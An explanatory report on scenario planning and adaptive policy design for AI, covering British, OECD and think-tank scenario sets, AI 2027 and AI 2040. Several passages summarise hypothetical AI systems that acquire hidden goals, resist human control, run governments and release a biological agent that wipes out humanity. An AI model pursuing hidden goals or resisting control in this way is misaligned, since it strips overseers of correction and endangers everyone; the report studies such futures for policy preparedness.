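# Scenario planning, signposts and adaptive design for the long-run development of AI

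## What does it mean to plan for several futures of AI at once?

In scenario planning, people prepare for an uncertain future by writing several accounts of how events might unfold and checking their decisions against each one. Armed forces, oil companies and governments have used it since the mid-twentieth century, and research institutes and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), usually together with signposts and adaptive plans. A signpost is an observation that planners choose in advance because it shows which future is becoming likelier or which assumption of a plan is failing. An adaptive plan sets out how to respond to what is happening and includes points at which the people in charge can change course. Planners use all three for AI because nobody can confidently predict how fast the technology will advance or how it will affect jobs, security and human control,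 and many decisions about it cannot wait.

### A forecast, a scenario and a plan

Suppose a labour ministry has to decide how to prepare for job losses from AI (the figures here are invented). One adviser brings a *forecast*, which states how likely a defined event is or when it will happen. This one gives a 30 percent chance that unemployment among office workers will pass 7 percent before the end of 2030. Its great merit is that anyone can check it later, but it gives the minister little to act on. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that a probability alone doesn't show a decision-maker whether any particular measure would change it.

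A second adviser brings two *scenarios*. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, which planners use to test plans, not to predict what will happen. In the first, AI systems become very capable but firms adopt them slowly because of liability rules and the cost of reorganising, and office jobs decline over fifteen years, mostly as people retire. In the second, firms hand a broad range of office work to the same systems within two years, and workers who retrain find that their new occupations are disappearing too. The scenarios differ in the speed of adoption, which is the *critical uncertainty* here, meaning a factor that greatly affects the outcome and whose course is unknown.

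The plan is what the ministry commits to do, with what money and by when. Suppose it intends to double its retraining programme. The advisers run a *stress test*, checking how the plan would perform in each scenario, and find that retraining works in the slow future but fails in the fast one. The ministry can respond with a *robust action*, one that does acceptably well across most of the futures considered, such as collecting monthly figures on job losses by occupation. It can also prepare a *contingent action*, which it takes only if a particular future begins to appear. For example, it could draft the law and build the payment system for emergency income support without putting either into use. An *adaptive pathway* is a planned sequence of such actions, with points at which the ministry can switch to another sequence.

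The ministry then needs to know when to switch. It might use the unemployment rate among office workers as its signpost and set a *trigger*, the rate at which it must begin a review or a response agreed in advance. The right trigger depends on the *lead time*, the time the ministry needs to notice a change, decide on a response and put it into effect. Suppose the rate is 4 percent and income support must be running when it reaches 7. If the rate climbs one point a year and the lead time is two years, the ministry must act at 5 percent. If the rate climbs two points a year, the ministry should have acted at 3 percent, which has already passed, so the signpost is useless. If the ministry cuts the lead time to six months by building the payment system beforehand, it can wait until 6 percent even if the rate climbs two points a year.

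Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement. Governments can wait for observed job losses before they activate labour policies, but they have to set up the systems first, because unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work.

The ministry might also use *backcasting*, which starts from a desired future, say one in which displaced workers keep most of their income, and works back to the steps that would lead there. Whichever future it fears most, the ministry has reason to avoid *lock-in*, a state in which an arrangement can no longer be changed at an acceptable cost. A twenty-year contract with a single training company could have that effect.

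### The AI terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A few companies build these models at great expense, much of it for *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run a model. According to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues, the compute used to train a frontier model has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks used to compare models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert-level academic questions, early models scored about 8 percent, and the best scored 37 percent by the beginning of 2026. Scores on a hard test can rise a lot in one year, but people disagree about how much that reveals about work outside the test.

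The *time horizon*, an attempt at a more practical measure, is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A horizon of five hours at 50 percent means that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a professional five hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. At that pace, the horizon would reach a forty-hour working week after three more doublings, or twenty-one months.

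*AI R&D automation* is the share of AI research and engineering done by AI systems. Planners watch it because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten every later step. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must be in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies that set such thresholds.

### Why AI is a case of deep uncertainty

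Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how a system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Roulette involves no deep uncertainty because everybody knows how the wheel turns, what the odds are and what a chip is worth, but for AI all three are unknown or disputed.

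Some researchers expect larger versions of present models, with modest refinements, to reach general human-level ability. Others think these models lack something essential, such as an internal model of the world or a grasp of cause and effect, and that only new ideas will supply it. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research itself. It might make years of progress in months, or shortages of hardware, data and theoretical insight might hold it back. Economists disagree about how quickly firms would adopt even a very capable system. Each combination of answers yields a different *trajectory*, the course of AI development over time, which could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate.

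The probabilities are also unsettled. Sarma and colleagues collected the following dates for human-level AI and closely related kinds of AI. The survey dates are those by which the median respondent saw a 50 percent chance of such AI arriving.

| Who gave the date | What they were dating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | The same | 2047 |
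| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus, 2020 | Artificial general intelligence, by the site's criteria | About 2070 |
| Forecasters on Metaculus, early 2026 | The same | About 2033 |
| Some leaders of frontier AI companies | Human-level AI | 2026 to 2029 |

Part of this spread comes from wording. In the 2023 survey, a change from "every task" to "full automation of labour" moved the median by 69 years, which is a reason to be wary of quoting either figure alone. But the review also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations, using the same definitions and data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. In one forecasting tournament, specialists and skilled generalist forecasters still differed widely about the risks of AI after months of structured argument.

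Such disagreement can be wide even about a well-defined event. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at about 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less. A research agency would start preparing at once if it believed the first group, but could reasonably wait if it believed the second.

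Two people who accept the same forecast may want opposite responses to it because their values differ, and better data on AI progress would not settle that disagreement. A security official may fear dangerous systems without safeguards, while an investor may fear early rules that burden small firms and prevent useful research.

It is possible to overdo the ignorance. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and in investment as fairly robust signals, and they take seriously that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Their low marks go to predictions of particular years and of economic effects. A planner can therefore treat some of the near future as more or less given and keep the scenarios for the rest. The review has a gap of its own on the other side, since it largely assumes that present investment and progress continue and leaves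 the possibility of a long stagnation undeveloped. (Language models drafted most of its text, under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it.)

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of AI also influence what they predict. Predicting an early date for a milestone attracts money and talent, which may bring the date forward, or alarms regulators, who may push it back.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public bodies' policies should hold up across several plausible futures, because there is no agreed trajectory even as far as 2030. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two ways policy fails when it rests on one contested forecast. The first is gridlock, where the ministry's advisers argue about the date and nobody builds the payment system. The second is overconfidence, where the ministry puts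 its whole budget into retraining and the fast future happens instead.

### Where the methods came from

Herman Kahn joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*. There he began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The writer Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", a term from film-making, as Art Kleiner recounts in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. By the mid-1960s the stories had multiplied into dozens of possible forecasts, many produced by mainframe computers, and the method was close to failing because it had become so complex.

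Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, revived it. In 1967 they took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, an American research centre. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from Shell's scenario archive, describes the exercise's two scenarios, one of free trade and steady growth and one of protectionism and state control. Shell's planning system at the time looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue.

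In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) admits that Shell's first attempts were not useful. Planners at its French company combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, but the resulting four scenarios did not help anyone make decisions. Neither did a later set of four for top management. The planners then studied the main actors one by one. They calculated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and shrink over the next five, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Wack called such facts predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, one can tell which towns downstream the flood will reach, and on which day.

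During 1972 and early 1973 the team warned Shell's managers that oil, then about $2 a barrel, could rise to as much as $10. The shock came in the winter of 1973, and by 1975 the price was $13. Shell had begun to economise and came through in better shape than most rivals. This is the founding success of scenario planning, but it is weak evidence for the method because it is one firm's good call on one event, told largely by the people who made it. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the familiar story as partly myth, spread by Wack and the consultants who followed, and argues that Shell also used its scenarios to influence governments and shape public ideas about oil's future. Even Kleiner, in an admiring account in strategy+business, concedes that the company often ignored its own warnings and made some very expensive investments as a result.

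Signposts, as the term is used here, come from military planning. In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to look thirty years ahead by extrapolating trends, just as the Soviet collapse made those trends worthless. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the Army's existing plan. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on, work out which could fail within the period, and define signposts that would reveal the failure. They then choose shaping actions, meant to make an assumption hold or fail as the organisation prefers, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book of the same name gives the example of a planned outdoor dinner. The plan assumes good weather, a forecast of rain that morning is the signpost, and the host can postpone or move indoors. For the ministry, the vulnerable assumption is that people who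 retrain find work. It might shape that outcome by subsidising employers who hire them, and hedge by preparing income support. Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, and relied on the weak test of whether planners found it useful.

Lempert and colleagues argued that any handful of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong, so analysts should use computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and search them for the conditions under which a strategy fails. The analysts look for a strategy that performs reasonably well in almost every scenario, rather than the best one for the likeliest future. In their test case, global economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, Lempert and colleagues found no fixed strategy that was robust, so they turned to strategies that adapt as information comes in.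 Researchers now call this approach and related ones "decision making under deep uncertainty". In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) also makes a political argument for the approach, which is that experts who offer predictions and are then surprised along with everyone else can lose the public's trust.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that a government has to plan for the whole range of AI futures, not just the most likely one. The paper compares its library of AI crises with the five scenarios in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. On a first assessment, every crisis fits at least two of the five, so officials can start preparing for it before they know which scenario they are in.

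## How are sets of AI scenarios built and used?

The labour ministry's two scenarios differed only in how fast firms adopt AI. A real government faces more unknowns, and each one at least doubles the number of possible futures. With two outcomes each, two unknowns give four futures and five give 32. Nobody can write 32 careful stories, and few officials would read them, so people who build scenario sets spend much of their effort deciding which futures to leave out. Those decisions determine which plans the set can test.

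### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a rapid project for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, the office listed 27 important unknowns, from the supply of computing power to public feeling about AI. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

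For each of the five questions, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. The low outcome for capability is AI that improves gradually and only responds when a person calls on it. The high outcome is an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, that sets its own goals and improves itself. The office admitted that two outcomes per question were unrealistically few, but it used them to reduce the number of scenarios and put the detail back afterwards.

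The office made the cuts using *morphological analysis*, a technique for problems with many factors that cannot be measured on a common scale. Analysts list the possible states of each factor, compare the states two at a time, and remove every combination containing two states that cannot coexist. With five factors of two states each, one incompatible pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still take any value (2 × 2 × 2). The office's checks removed 19 combinations and left 13, which would take at least three incompatible pairs.

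The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same technique and published some of its reasons for rejecting pairs. One of its factors is that a single developer leads all competitors by at least a year. Another is that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These two conflict if the front-runner is an American company, as the centre seems to have assumed, because every Chinese company is then at least a year behind. The centre removed every combination that contained both, unless it also contained an international agreement on AI. It presumably made this exception because the front-runner might then be a joint project of several countries.

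Most exclusions are less clear-cut. The centre also excluded every future in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy while AI cannot yet speed up AI research at least threefold, arguing that governments would not treat AI as such a priority without that acceleration. This political judgement is doubtful, since governments can race for a technology because of what they expect it to become. One of the newer British scenarios combines slow progress with export controls, conflict in East Asia and rival American and Chinese blocs, which is close to the future the centre excluded.

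The centre dropped another combination it considered plausible, where powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. So a future may be missing from a set because it is impossible, unlikely or just less interesting to the people who built the set, and readers can't tell which from the scenarios alone.

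In Britain, experts voted on the 13 remaining scenarios and chose five that were diverse and interesting. This is a sensible way to pick test cases, but it gives no reason to think that the five were more likely than the other eight.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set, whose low end for capability no longer described any leading system. The update has six uncertainties and now separates job losses from how widely firms use AI. As in the first set, the office scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and the ends of the scale mark the limits of what it considers plausible for 2030. Even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026.

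The five scenarios follow three trajectories to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
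| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(Slow Burn's score for access is 3 in the scenario itself but 2 in an annex.)

In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all software, but firms adopt AI only about as fast as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century, and AI company valuations fall in 2028. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. Businesses adopt them cheaply, and criminals and hostile states use them for cyberattacks that run for weeks.

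AI is also equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, two American companies control the leading systems, firms automate whole roles, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Take-Off adds an arms race and a leading system that has acquired hidden goals in training and resists human control.

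The scores show why the office considered factors other than capability. Open Frontier has weaker AI than Augmented Growth but displaces more workers, because firms use AI to replace people rather than assist them.

The scores also show that the set lacks the labour ministry's slow future, in which AI is very capable but adoption is slow. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed capable AI would spread, and that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. The 2023 set included such a case, with 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the office merged it into Take-Off.

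Safety has a similar gap. In 2023, one scenario with the highest capability scored 4 for safety, but its successor, Take-Off, scores 1, so the only very fast future in the new set is also dangerous. If a plan fails in that scenario, an official has to work out whether the speed or the loss of control caused the failure.

### Varying capability alone

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took a narrower approach. Its expert group planned to study how AI might evolve before discussing the effects on particular sectors, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025). *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes four scenarios that differ only in what AI can do, with progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating.

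They scored each scenario on nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking about one's own reasoning, learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and acting as a robot in natural surroundings. The scores use existing OECD scales, on which 5 is roughly human level. At the end of 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on each.

Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios concrete by extrapolating time horizons at a 50 percent success rate. For software, they started from a horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

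| Scenario | Assumption about the horizon | Software horizon, mid-2030 | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | 3 | 2 | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Doubles at the present rate | 24 days | 4 | 3 | Computer chips under Moore's law |
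| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster | Over a month | 5 | 4 | The cost of DNA sequencing |

The paper's evidence ends in October 2025. About eight doublings fit between then and mid-2030, which would turn 137 minutes into some 585 hours. That is 24 days of round-the-clock work, but a person working forty hours a week would need more than fourteen weeks. The paper's 4-hour figure for a stall was out of date before the paper appeared in February 2026, since Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours in December 2025.

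The date of the fastest scenario depends heavily on how much faster each doubling comes than the last, and Hobbs and colleagues call their figure of 10 percent relatively arbitrary. At 30 percent, AI would reach the scenario's capabilities in 2027, at 3 percent in 2034, and with no acceleration by 2037. Some of the experts they consulted expected slow progress up to 2030 and these capabilities in some later decade. A ministry that prepares for this scenario and doesn't see it by 2030 may still need those preparations later.

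Progress is also uneven across tasks. The horizon for autonomous driving has doubled only about every twenty months, so even in the fastest scenario a car drives for one day without human help. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added eight variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the rest. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems are creative and can carry out long tasks but can't retain anything they learn after training. This could matter a good deal to the labour ministry, because such a system would more easily replace a contractor hired for a single job than an employee who has spent years learning how the firm works.

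The OECD scenarios vary only in AI capability, which makes them easy to compare and lets any ministry add its own assumptions about adoption. Hobbs and colleagues also list the evidence for and against each scenario, so a reader can see what would have to be true for it to happen. But the scenarios don't specify who controls AI, whether it is safe, how quickly firms use it or what happens to jobs. In the British set, scenarios with the same level of capability score either 2 or 4 for job displacement. A labour ministry with only the OECD scenarios would have to work out the effects on jobs, which matter most to it, for itself.

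### Speed and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept the nine that depended least on one another. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. After discarding the bad ones, the centre grouped the rest into roughly ten types of future and published five scenarios with two endings each.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, bases its scenarios on two questions: whether AI research by AI drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. The centre has good reasons to consider concentration as well as speed. A developer with a long lead has more time to work on safety, and governments can intervene more easily when they have only one company to deal with. But a dominant company may become too powerful for governments to challenge, and European countries could become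 dependent on it.

The "Plateau" scenario illustrates the use of two endings. High-quality training data runs short, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, and investors lose patience. In early 2027 the fictional leading company bets on a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In the first ending the gains are modest. AI shares collapse and many start-ups fold, but useful products survive and most people have time to adapt. In the second ending the bet succeeds, and within months a rival releases an open-weight model that is about as good. Outsiders remove its safeguards by December 2027, and automated attacks overwhelm retailers and local governments. A plan that relied on slow progress would do well in the first ending but could fail within a year in the second.

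The Centre for Future Generations' set is less useful to a labour ministry. The centre considered including a rise of five percentage points in American unemployment as a factor, but dropped it because it was a consequence of the other factors. Its stories also include political responses. In the second ending of "Plateau", the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of very large models. Including such responses makes the stories more believable, but an official who wants to know what would happen without the ban can't use that ending as it stands.

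### Leaving out policy and probabilities

The British scenarios avoid that problem by leaving out new British government policies. If a scenario included a generous unemployment benefit, the ministry couldn't use that scenario to test whether one was needed, and departments with rival proposals would each need their own set of scenarios.

The Government Office for Science's scenarios leave out government responses, so unemployment reaches recession levels and the government does nothing. The office itself called such inaction implausible. Leaving out policy also made the first set gloomy, since most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require it, and the office deliberately excluded benign futures. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to restore some balance. That scenario departs slightly from this approach, because the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain,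 have agreed safety standards for the most capable AI, which presumably required a decision by the British government.

Government responses also change the economy that the scenario describes. In Transformation Economy, people who have lost jobs or wages spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth that AI would have brought. Government income support would weaken that effect. A test of income support against the scenario will understate what the policy achieves unless the tester estimates this change separately.

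Neither the Government Office for Science nor Hobbs and colleagues assign probabilities to their scenarios. The office argues that more data and calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, and the OECD's experts had little confidence in their own predictions. Another reason to leave out probabilities is that officials might plan only for the scenario rated most likely.

But a minister with a limited budget has to weigh the scenarios, and without probabilities may treat all five as equally likely or favor the most vivid. Leaving out probabilities can also lose useful information. The nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed described levels of performance in 2030 that matched the two middle scenarios, though all of them considered a wide range plausible. Some groups do publish probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, which also varies only the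 speed of progress, estimated in August 2026 that there was a 5 percent chance of a plateau over the following 36 months. The lack of probabilities does little harm when a ministry is looking for the weak points of a plan, but it is a real handicap when the ministry has to decide how much to spend on fixing them.

### Backcasting, stress tests and shocks

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises, and the labour ministry could use them all.

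In a stress test, officials take each of the five scenarios and ask what would help or hinder a policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. The ministry's plan to double retraining does best in Augmented Growth, where new occupations appear. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, displaced workers often have to accept much lower pay and few good new jobs emerge, so retraining helps only if it leads to one of those jobs. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, half of the displaced workers find no new job.

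That result suggests the ministry should also test income support. In Transformation Economy, revenue from taxes on wages falls just as welfare spending rises, and much of the profit from AI goes abroad. A benefit financed by income tax would run short of money when people needed it most. In Take-Off, owners of capital in Britain do very well, so a tax on them might pay for the benefit, but it would raise less in Transformation Economy. The ministry would have missed this if it had tested only its main plan, or if its scenarios had described only AI's abilities.

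For the backcasting exercise, suppose the ministry wants displaced workers to keep most of their income through 2030. The large job losses in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029, so the ministry must be able to make payments by the start of that year. With a two-year lead time, work has to begin at the start of 2027. The Government Office for Science also advises officials to separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence. For example, the ministry can draft the law and build the payment system, but it has little say over what American companies charge for AI.

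The third exercise introduces a shock, and the office distinguishes three kinds. A policy that everyone expected to work may fail, for instance because nobody can check a very general AI system in every possible use. A familiar trend may break, for example if the leading companies stop catching up with one another and one pulls far ahead. Or something unexpected may happen, possibly something welcome, such as worldwide support for common safety standards. Officials then ask whether the shock makes some scenarios more likely and what they could prepare in advance. For the ministry, an obvious shock would be its new payment system failing in the first month of mass redundancies.

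### How the health department adapted the set

The British scenarios are deliberately general, and the Government Office for Science expects departments to rework them. The Department of Health and Social Care did so in an exercise that the office describes as a model for others.

The department stopped treating capability as uncertain. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the British health and care system would deploy it, govern it and benefit from it. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a narrower meaning:

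- Access became the question of whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and on whom that makes it dependent.
- Security became the question of whether regulation can control the risks without making Britain uncompetitive.
- Adoption came to include whether the system builds up its own expertise or ends up locked into one supplier's platform.
- Global cooperation became a choice between building AI in Britain and buying it, together with Britain's influence over international standards.

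The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to put the system under more strain. It compared their effects on the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. Staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing. Staff coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and revised the scenarios.

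Assuming high capability was reasonable for a department with limited time. Even in Slow Burn, AI outperforms experts in some fields by 2030, and hospitals will need many of the same preparations whether progress is fast or very fast. Using the same list of effects for every scenario is worth copying, because it stops each author from dwelling on whatever they found most interesting.

Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier is harder to defend. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare, and many start-ups collapse in 2028, which would disrupt any hospital that had reorganised its work around one of them. Open Frontier has frequent attacks on critical infrastructure, and cheap open-weight models that might free hospitals from dependence on a single supplier. The three remaining scenarios all score 4 or 5 for adoption, so unless the department varied adoption separately,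 they can't show what happens if doctors and patients reject AI. The published case ends with the revised scenarios and doesn't mention any decision that the department changed because of them.

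## What do detailed storylines and crisis exercises add?

The British and OECD scenarios describe 2030 in outline and leave out most of the decisions along the way. A detailed storyline follows one path and states who does what, when, and how everyone else responds. Suppose the labour ministry writes a storyline for Take-Off in which the big insurers dismiss most of their claims staff in March 2029. The payment system for income support is ready, but parliament has just dissolved for an election without passing the law it needs. Writing out the storyline reveals this clash of dates, which a table of scores from 1 to 5 would not.

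A detailed storyline covers less ground, so the ministry has learned nothing about Slow Burn. Its story is also unlikely to come true as written. If the story depends on ten events in a row, each with an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. A set of outlines covers more ground, but it can make it easy to miss that a scenario needs something nobody has had time to build, or that an actor has an obvious reason to behave differently. The Centre for Future Generations tried to combine breadth and detail by writing year-by-year storylines for all five of its scenarios.

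### AI 2027

The best-known storyline about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the organisation, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Millions of people have read it, including the American vice-president, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published a long interview with Kokotajlo.

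The story starts in mid-2025 and advances a few months at a time, then month by month in 2027. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models help build their successors. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of these models. In March new training methods produce a model that writes code better than the best human programmers. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which speeds up the company's AI research fiftyfold, so it makes about a year of ordinary progress each week.

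The authors published forecasts to support these dates. To estimate when AI would outperform the best programmers, they extrapolated time horizons and benchmark scores. For the later milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that time by the speed-up they expected from AI at each stage. At a speed-up of fifty, four years of unaided work would take about a month. If chip shortages or slow experiments held the speed-up to five, it would take nearly ten months, so the fast finish depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies, governments and AI systems.

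In October 2027 the public learns of evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has an ending for each choice. In one, the committee keeps using it because a Chinese company is close behind. According to a summary by The NESS (2026), a sceptical blog, the resulting AI runs governments and speeds up medical research for a while, then releases a biological agent that wipes out humanity. In the other ending, the committee restrains Agent-4 and builds safer systems, but a very small group ends up controlling them.

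Neither ending of *AI 2027* was a recommendation. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi notes that critics faulted the scenario for offering no practical way forward. Zvi describes its better ending as a last-minute gamble, written to succeed in order to show that success was possible.

### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the same group, AI Futures Project, then proposed testing a policy for advanced AI by having its supporters write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any actor has a better move than the one in the story. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw. Unlike the officials in the stress tests described earlier, who ran a plan through futures somebody else had written, the supporters have to write the future themselves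 and show how their policy changes it.

One example is a law that makes AI developers strictly liable, so that they pay for any harm their systems cause even if they were careful. Suppose Congress passes it in 2026 and events then follow *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company without knowing whether it is aligned, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and give up the lead. Research is moving at fifty times the normal pace, so two months of it equals more than eight years of ordinary research. The law may have prevented some risky public releases before this point, but it has little influence on this decision, because no court would be left to award damages if Agent-4 took over.

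Supporters of liability can answer that they are worried about something else, such as criminals misusing AI, and that courts would still exist to punish a developer for that. They can also say that liability was meant to solve only part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts both answers, but asks people who give the second to describe a future in which their measure makes a difference, and to consider how far that future differs from the one they expect.

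The example is also limited because it tests the law only at the last decision. Insurers facing enormous claims might have refused to cover OpenBrain in 2026, and OpenBrain might then have developed its models more slowly. A fair test would follow the law's effects on investors, insurers and rival companies over the whole period.

Retraining, the labour ministry's original plan, does badly when tested in the same way. The usual argument for it is that earlier technologies created new jobs for the people they displaced. In a storyline where AI does all office work, displaced workers move into manual jobs, and the writer has to say how many such jobs exist and how soon automated researchers will develop capable robots. If a course takes two years and the robots arrive in three, graduates have one year of work before robots can replace them.

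The best evidence for the method comes from its inventors' own drafting. While writing a story in which the United States and China paused AI development before AI overtook the best programmers, they realised that each country would need to verify that the other had stopped, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story, and raised its priority in their policy advice. A story that works doesn't prove that a policy is good, because the policy might fail in most other futures. The AI Futures Project recommends checking for this too.

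### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) applied scenario scrutiny to a complete strategy of their own, Plan A, in *AI 2040*. In their story, governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues predict what would follow if governments adopted Plan A, without predicting that governments will adopt it.

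Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its main steps are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race, declare their computing power and pause new training |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in inspected data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together |
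| Mid-2030s | Both stop at the level of the best human experts and use these systems to study alignment |
| About 2040 | Governments give AI systems they trust the final say over such matters as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

The two governments don't trust each other, so they rely on inspection. Only a handful of companies design and make advanced AI chips, so the governments can control the supply of new ones. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and the authors expect them to find about 98.5 percent. Inspectors from each country then monitor the other's data centres. Under a rule the authors call total research transparency, companies must publish their training methods so that outsiders can check for danger and other companies can catch up.

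Ordinary life still changes very fast. AI takes most office jobs, and the American government pays every citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans in the story have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

The plan rests on several assumptions that the authors state openly. They think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, that nobody yet knows how to control it, and that the leading company won't slow down on its own. They chose to write an American government that makes good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. They also assume that China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race, and that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

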